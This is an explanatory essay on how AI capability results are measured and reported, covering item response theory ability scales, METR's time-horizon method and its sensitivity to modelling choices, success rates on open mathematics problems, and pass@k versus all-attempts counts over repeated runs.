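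### Checks, pooled data and partial marks

Defenders of IRT can answer part of this objection with diagnostic tests, such as hiding some of the results, fitting the model to the rest and checking whether it predicts the hidden ones. Land and Bikel did this and found that the predictions were good overall, with the worst errors in the parts of the collection with the most wrong answer keys.

Another test checks whether an individual model's results fit the curve. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies such checks to 192 models and more than 5,000 safety questions, and finds that they can reveal when a developer has changed a model without announcing it. Model B from the invented benchmark fails this check. The Rasch model gives it an ability of about 0.5, the same as model A, because the two have the same total. At that ability it should have solved about 62 easy items and 3 hard ones,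 but it solved 25 of each. The first result is nearly 8 standard deviations too low and the second is 13 too high, so any report of its ability estimate should include a warning.

When there are too few models, researchers need more data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should publish results for every item, which would let researchers combine them. *Joint Estimation* analyzed 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards together, which shows the scale this could reach, though only 57 of the entries appeared solely on the newer leaderboard.

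*Joint Estimation* also proposes using the probability a model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice question as a fractional response, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. This distinguishes a model that gives the correct option a probability of 90% from one that gives it 40%, even though both may choose it and get the same ordinary mark. In the simulations, adding 50 models with fractional responses to 100 with ordinary marks improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with ordinary marks.

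The gain depends on right-or-wrong marks and probabilities measuring the same thing, but for 22 models on both leaderboards, the marks tended to give higher abilities than the probabilities did. Many companies also don't reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability to report. Probabilities are therefore least available for the leading models, whose partial progress people most want to measure.

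### What the number leaves out

An ability estimate is easiest to understand when the reader can see the items. On CAISI's scale, a model rated 800 should solve half of the tasks at difficulty 800, a quarter of those at 1000 and a tenth of those at 1200. If an evaluator published a few example tasks at each level, a lay reader could see what those chances mean in practice. From the rating alone, the reader can't tell whether a task at 1000 is a school competition problem or a break-in to a protected computer, or which problems the model solved.

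## The case for measuring difficulty in human working time

An ability scale is easier to understand if readers already know its unit. Someone who has never seen a benchmark's tasks can picture five hours of a programmer's work, but not a rating of 800. METR, the Berkeley group that timed programmers on its tasks, therefore reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear.

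### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its results, describes the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do each task, usually with the same instructions as the models, and time them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. If there are no reliable times, use an estimate instead.
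2. Run the model on each task several times, usually six or eight, and mark each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. Read off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is:

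P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80% gives a length of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve puts the 50% and 80% horizons further apart.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note for METR, Alexander Barry gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart in February. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a β of about 0.6. With that slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third:

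| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five should plan around the one-hour figure, not the 12-hour one. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. On this curve, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds.

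### An ability scale with the difficulties fixed in advance

If β is the same for every model, METR's curve is a Rasch curve in which the model's ability is β log h and the task's difficulty is β log t. In ordinary item response theory, researchers estimate the difficulties from the models' results, whereas METR gets them from how long the tasks take people.

Fixing the difficulties in advance avoids two of the problems with ability scales. METR can fit each model separately, so it does not need results from hundreds of models, and a new model's results do not change the old models' scores. A task that no model has solved also has a definite place on the scale.

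METR has to assume that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty partly from the models' results, then compared it with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

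The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's figures may therefore be good measures of ability even where the conversion into minutes is wrong. But that conversion is the main reason to prefer a time horizon to an ordinary ability scale.

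### A test with few long tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

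Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes and lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Adding more long tasks also made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

This improvement did not last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated". The table shows how the intervals changed as models came close to solving the whole suite. Its first two rows are from January, before METR corrected an error that had raised the estimates for recent models.

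| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The upper ends of the last two intervals, 55 and 66 hours, are far longer than any task in the suite, so they come from extending the curve.

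The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She also reported that of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. This count depends on the estimated lengths but not on the shape of a curve, and it shows that the model could do some very long tasks.

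### How modelling choices move the estimate

Barry's note came after METR corrected its software on 3 March 2026. The software had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so Claude Opus 4.6's corrected estimate of 12 hours implies an earlier estimate of at most about 15 hours.

Barry then tried other reasonable analyses. The table shows how some of them change the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model most affected because it was closest to the end of the suite.

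| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None (corrected method) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Use the same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Giving the model perfect results on the short tasks lowers its 50% horizon, even though its results have improved. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the curve has to flatten to fit the failures. This lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% one. Without those failures, the model's 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. The version with a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks best, which is a good reason to take its lower estimate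 seriously.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding a handful of public machine learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on these than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. More likely, the model is good at this kind of task, and a few tasks can move the horizon by hours.

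Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the largest ones tend to be too large, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon by 36%, though anything from no reduction to 60% was possible.

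METR also introduces a bias in the other direction by averaging only the successful human attempts. A task that most people failed then looks no harder than one that everyone finished in the same time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

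All the alternatives in the table fall within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last barely does. Reporting the interval therefore covers most of the disagreement about method, which reporting only "12 hours" would hide.

### What "at least 16 hours" means

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR considered this about the longest horizon its existing tasks could measure. Only five of those tasks took people 16 hours or more.

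Five tasks can't establish much. By the method used earlier for small tiers, a model that solved all five would have a lower bound of 55% on its true success rate for similar tasks, barely enough to support a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If it solved four, the bound would be 34%. METR's estimate also uses the shorter tasks, but only by assuming that the curve continues in the same way.

"At least 16 hours" is more honest than an exact figure such as 25 hours, because it tells readers that the model had reached the limit of the test. But it also sounds like a guaranteed minimum, even though the 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours, and even that lower bound assumes the task lengths are exact. "Too high for our tasks to measure well, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours" would be clumsier but would not imply a guaranteed minimum. It would also discourage people from ranking two models that both score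 "at least 16 hours", since either could be far ahead.

### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR has since published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week means 40 hours, these tasks are longer than any in the January suite.

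The models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based only on automatically scored tasks would not reflect either weakness.

Adding longer tasks removes the old ceiling but makes human times harder to obtain. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. For a single 40-hour task, that would be around 160 hours of paid work, and some attempts would probably fail. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may level off again for a stretch at these lengths, where a much longer horizon could reflect only a small gain in ability.

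Human time may also become a poor measure of difficulty for very long projects, because people can divide them up. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since each can be solved separately. Cotra suspects that many software projects of several months are more like bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

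### What a long horizon does not mean

A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any 16-hour job or work unattended for 16 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. Faisal's headline could easily lead a reader to think that AI can do any job that takes a week. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart online to suggest, often outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, a reading METR itself rejects.

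A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its chance of solving any particular one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon on the original suite was a little over two hours. It always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if its chance of success depended only on the task's length.

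The human times also come from people who are new to the work, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

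Evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected 80% horizons with OpenAI's data on work inside the company and found that the projections were 33 times too long. Naam derived those projections from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's measurements of the models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

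METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled newcomer 12 hours, though the true task length at that success rate could be as low as 5 hours or as high as 66. This result applies only to self-contained software tasks that a computer can score.

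## The case for reporting the hardest problems solved, and how many were tried

An open problem is a mathematical question that no one has yet answered, so nobody can measure how long people take to solve it. Yet solving one may be the most impressive thing a model does, and on this view a report should present that result first, before any average.

An average can hide such a success almost completely, since solving one research problem that had defeated specialists for decades raises a model's score on a 400-item benchmark by only a quarter of a percentage point. The success is also hard to attribute to luck or memorisation, because nobody guesses a long proof and there was no existing solution to memorise. Failures also matter less in mathematics than in programming. A programmer has little use for an agent that breaks the code nine times out of ten, but a mathematician who gets one correct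 proof in ten tries has proved a theorem, provided that someone can tell which proof is correct.

A benchmark of problems with known answers could not have shown that AI models were capable of the mathematics they produced in autumn 2026. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026). In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results, including one that narrowed the region where the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, could fail. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis while working with internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

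### A numerator without a denominator

These successes don't show how often the models fail, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted. By the method used earlier for small tiers, one success in one try is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, while one success in 500 tries at similar problems is compatible with a rate as low as 0.01%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an announcement mentions only the success.

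In August 2026 OpenAI announced AI results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get those ten results. That would be a success rate of about 2%, but a rumour is weak evidence of how many problems were tried.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who has followed AI in mathematics closely, complained about this kind of evidence in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In the published version, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wrote that most of it did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, draw four shortcomings from the lecture and add the last item below:

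1. Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody else knows the success rate.
2. They often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
3. Mathematicians may have steered the model. The Navier–Stokes announcement, for example, set off a debate about how much people had contributed.
4. Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the training data.
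5. Different models seldom attempt the same problems, so we don't know which is best or when models first became able to solve them.

The fourth shortcoming is that solutions differ in how much new work they require, so a problem's reputation is only a rough guide to how hard it was to solve. A model may reproduce a forgotten proof, or it may combine known techniques in a way that would count as good research if a person had done it. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed.

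In a declaration that Tao published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medallists accept that models can solve major open problems but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark at all, which they consider harmful to mathematics. Reporting attempts and failures more fully would not meet that objection, but it would answer much of Tao's complaint about the evidence. Three projects have since published the number of problems they tried.

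### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. AI companies and hobbyists have solved enough of them that the catalogue has become an informal benchmark. Bloom has criticised this use because the problems vary hugely in difficulty and importance. Many of those that AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous in their field and the subject of numerous papers. A report that AI has solved an Erdős problem could refer to either kind.

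In August 2026, 652 of the 1,217 problems in the catalogue were still unsolved. Bloom selected 68 of these that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and Epoch AI made them into a benchmark. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom acknowledges that the choice is subjective, but he made it before anyone knew which problems the models would solve.

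Models work alone, without internet access, and have one attempt at each problem. They must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for the first five models. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

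Two successes are too few to rank models by percentage alone. If all five models had been equally able, both successes would have gone to the same model by chance about one time in five. But Astra solved those two problems in all ten attempts Epoch made on them, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The score also depended on the model's price. Epoch did not yet know what Astra would cost, so it measured spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, which raised the cost of a third solution to $405, and Epoch removed that solution from the score. The benchmark can also underrate a model that finds an argument but can't write it in Lean. The proof that settled the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

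Relaxing the rules changes the count a great deal, even though the 68 problems stay the same:

| What is counted | Problems solved | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each, at most $300 | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, solved at least once, with extra attempts and larger budgets | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, by any method, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which lists solutions by people as well as by AI. Many of these solutions come from OpenAI's October release. The 25% is the share of problems solved within three months, and no single model solved that many under the benchmark's rules.

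The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Someone who saw only the costs of the successful attempts would conclude that solving a major open problem is very cheap.

Counting the problems solved takes as much care as counting the problems tried. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean collection. The agent resolved nine, but some of the statements were parts or variants of a larger problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously solved. Their own benchmark has a milder version of this overlap. Three of its 68 conjectures give different answers to one question about colouring the plane, so a proof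 of any one of them would immediately settle the other two.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company grouped them into 372 results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. News coverage repeated the figure of 4,000 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), for instance, gives it directly under the headline.

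Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, an analysis for the research group Paradigm 3, report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The success rate depends on which of these to count:

| What is counted | Approximate number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 372 | 9% |
| Full solutions | 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

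OpenAI withdrew three proofs in the first few days and repaired 14 others. Even if all three had been full solutions, the rate would still round to 6%.

The 6% is the fairest short answer to "how many of the problems did the model solve?", but it counts every partial result as a failure. One of these is the October result on the Riemann hypothesis, which proved that a certain function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have been. It left the hypothesis open, yet Leech and colleagues describe its significance as unprecedented. Counting partial results separately and naming the most important ones would serve readers better than giving a single rate.

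An earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. If that rate counted results of every kind, the comparable October figure is 9%. This drop doesn't show that the model got worse, because there is no reason to think the two sets of problems were the same. A company that moves from a short list of promising problems to 4,000 problems from across mathematics should expect a lower rate, even with a better model. Outsiders can't use the two rates to measure progress without knowing how OpenAI chose each set.

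The release did address some of Tao's other complaints. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which leaves little room for human steering. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But the company published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The most impressive result, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, so the computation it required can't be inferred from the three-hour average.

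That average also seems to leave out the failures. Leech and colleagues put the cost of three hours of ChatGPT Pro at very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 17 problems for every full solution. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution costs $1,700 to $17,000. Epoch's figure of $10,000 falls within that range, though Epoch used different problems and rules.

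### First Proof's third batch

A group of mathematicians runs First Proof, a series of tests that use research problems with unpublished solutions. The contributors have already solved the problems in their own work. First Proof (2026) reports the third batch, in which five AI systems had 24 hours to attempt ten problems without human input. Every problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the written proofs without knowing which system had produced them.

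| System | Correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold built on GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone and cost about 50 times as much. A report that gave only ProofCouncil's score of 9 out of 10 would hide how much of that performance a buyer could get for $36. With only ten problems, the solve rates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for 9 out of 10 runs from 60% to 98%.

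This batch introduced negative marks, so a system would score higher by giving no answer than a wrong one. The change matters because the argument that failures are harmless assumes that someone can easily tell good proofs from bad. Expert graders had found this laborious in the second batch. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the models produced a lot of garbage along with their correct proofs. Lean checks formal proofs automatically, but First Proof accepts proofs in ordinary language, which people have to read.

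An advantage of human grading is that referees can judge whether a proof credits earlier work, which bears on Tao's worry about the literature. They found adequate citations in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions. But referees must also judge what counts as solved. In the second batch, some proofs had flaws so close to the line between minor and major that Howlett gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

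### Why 3%, 6% and 90% can all be fair

Each of these projects disclosed how many problems its systems tried, yet the success rates differ by a factor of 30. Part of the difference comes from the systems tested, which included OpenAI's internal model and ProofCouncil as well as GPT-6 Astra. But Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof's third batch, about a month after a pre-release version of it solved 3% of those in FrontierMath Erdős. On the Rasch curve, that gap corresponds to about 4.3 units of difficulty, slightly more than the distance between the easy and hard tiers of the invented benchmark.

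| | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's release | First Proof, third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 2 of 68 (3%) | about 234 of 4,000 (6%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Selection | Chosen by Bloom as especially hard and interesting | Chosen by OpenAI, on unclear criteria | Already solved by the contributors |
| Known solution | None | None | At most 12 pages |
| Accepted answer | Lean proof | Paper, sometimes with a Lean proof | Written proof that experts judge correct |

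If a problem has a known 12-page solution, existing methods can solve it in a short argument. An open problem may not have such a solution, and specialists have usually made many failed attempts at a famous one. For the Erdős benchmark, people had also been running AI models on the catalogue for months before Bloom selected the problems, and he could not choose any that had already been solved. Older models were therefore likely to score close to zero on the problems that remained.

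The rates are useful for different decisions. The First Proof rate is relevant to a mathematician who needs a short proof of a plausible step in an argument. Someone with $300 to spend on a famous Erdős problem should expect odds closer to 3%. The 6% is one company's rate on a large and varied collection, and an outsider can't apply it to a new problem without knowing what was in that collection.

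None of the three is the success rate of AI on "open problems" in general, because no such rate exists. Tao points out in *Math 2.0* (2026) that there are infinitely many mathematical problems, with no limit to their difficulty, and that most at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. A test's makers could get almost any percentage from the same model by choosing harder or easier problems.

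### Ranking problems without looking at who solved them

One way to limit this freedom is to rank problems by a rule that ignores whether AI has solved them. djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then checked what had happened to the top 100. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

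The historical comparison is the most useful part because it shows how quickly people were solving the same 100 problems before, a baseline that a company's list of successes lacks. It also provides some evidence against the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly where a computer can search for a counterexample. If that were true, AI's hardest successes would be a poor guide to the rest of mathematics. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was similar, at 78 of 372.

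Mentions measure attention, though, which is only loosely related to difficulty. Papers may cite a conjecture often because many other theorems depend on it. OpenAI's results suggest that the most prominent problems are not always the hardest for models. Leech and colleagues report that the release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rated most important. That is a rate of 18% if OpenAI posed all 500, and higher if it posed fewer. If each of the 90 corresponds to a separate result, the other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most about 8%. The rate may be higher for the famous problems because OpenAI put more effort into them, or because decades of partial results gave the model more to build on.

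djbinder's 32% combines the work of several companies and of people with AI assistance, so it isn't any model's success rate either. Nobody has published how many attempts these companies and people made on the problems that are still open.

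## The case for reporting results over repeated attempts

A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. The last of the six answers therefore gives two counts over k attempts at each item: the number of items solved at least once (pass@k) and the number solved every time (pass^k).

Researchers looking for the limit of a model's ability want the count of problems solved at least once, because a single success shows that a problem is within reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) adds that this count also indicates future performance, since later models will probably solve reliably what current ones solve occasionally. This reasoning fails on multiple-choice tests, where enough random guesses will eventually include the correct answer.

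Users mostly want the second count. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that people want an agent to finish a task without repeated requests. For the same reason, users would plan around METR's 80% time horizon rather than its 50% one.

### Two models that both score 90%

Two more invented models, E and F, each make five independent attempts at every item. Model E has a 90% chance of solving any item on each attempt. Model F always solves the same 90% of the items and never solves the rest.

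| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Solved at least once in five attempts | 99.999% | 90% |
| Solved every time in five attempts | 59% | 90% |

Model E's figures are 1 − 0.1⁵ and 0.9⁵. Model E is better for someone who can check answers and retry, while model F is better for someone who needs dependable work, especially if they can learn which items it fails.

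For a benchmark of n items, let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving item i on one attempt. The two counts, as shares of the benchmark, are averages over the items:

Solved at least once = (1/n) Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Solved every time = (1/n) Σpᵢᵏ

With one attempt, both formulas give the ordinary average score. With more attempts, their results also depend on how much the chance of success varies between items. Models E and F are the two extremes. If we know only that a model's average is 90%, the share of items it solves in all of five attempts could be anywhere from 59% to 90%.

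Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent with a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of its tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. By the formulas above, it would solve 75% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 8% on all five. An agent with a 35% chance on every task would solve 88% at least once and 0.5% on all five.

Differences in difficulty are one source of this variation. Model A from the first section, which follows the Rasch curve and scores 25%, would solve 60% of the 400 items at least once in five attempts and 2%, nearly all of them easy, every time. For model B, even the scores by tier don't determine either figure, because 25% in a tier could mean that it always solves a quarter of the items or that it solves every item a quarter of the time. Real models often behave more like model F than model E. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's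 repeated runs on one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail.

### Estimating the counts from a few runs

The obvious way to estimate either count is to put each item's observed success rate into the formulas, but this gives biased results. Suppose a model solves an item in four of five runs, and we want its chance of succeeding twice in a row. Squaring the observed rate gives 64%. But only 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the unbiased estimate is 60%. In general, if the model succeeds in s of N runs:

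Solved at least once in k attempts: 1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

Solved every time in k attempts: C(s, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. The benchmark's result is the average over the items. These formulas work only if the evaluator has done at least k runs.

Researchers predict results for more attempts than they have run by estimating how the chances of success are distributed over the items. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five runs per item to predict results over 60 attempts, and checked the predictions against 80 runs. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the biased method. On a benchmark of 30 competition problems, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct formulas whenever there are enough runs.

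More runs can't replace more items, though. If we treat a benchmark's items as a sample of similar tasks, Milletarì and Kundu show that the error in the average score has two sources:

Standard error² = (variance between items + variance between runs / N) / number of items

On a 100-item benchmark, model E's standard error falls from 3 points after one run to 1.3 after five, while model F's stays at 3 points because every run gives the same result.

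### How success grows with more attempts

Weak models can solve surprisingly many problems if they are allowed to keep trying. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench's software tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

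Those extra successes are useful only if someone can recognise them. Software tests can often do this, but a mathematics answer may have no automatic check. On problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used majority voting or a scoring model to choose one final answer, the success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting stops helping because, with enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

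Brown and colleagues also found that the at-least-once count often follows a power law, so once a model has solved most of the items, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, for some constant b. That was puzzling, because if a model has probability p of solving an item on each attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls much faster. With a 10% chance per attempt, for example, the model would fail all 50 attempts only 0.5% of the time.

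Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The overall failure rate falls more slowly because of a small group of items that the model has only a tiny chance of solving on each attempt. An item with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of remaining unsolved after 50 attempts, so these items make up a growing share of the unsolved ones.

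If the model's chances p of solving each item in one attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of items unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the unsolved share falls as k⁻ᵇ when the density of items near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. A smaller b means that a larger share of items are nearly impossible. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share. The unsolved share can therefore fall at very different rates on two benchmarks where a model has the same average score.

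### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath

In October 2025 Epoch AI published a similar experiment on 290 FrontierMath problems from Tiers 1 to 3.

| Runs of GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

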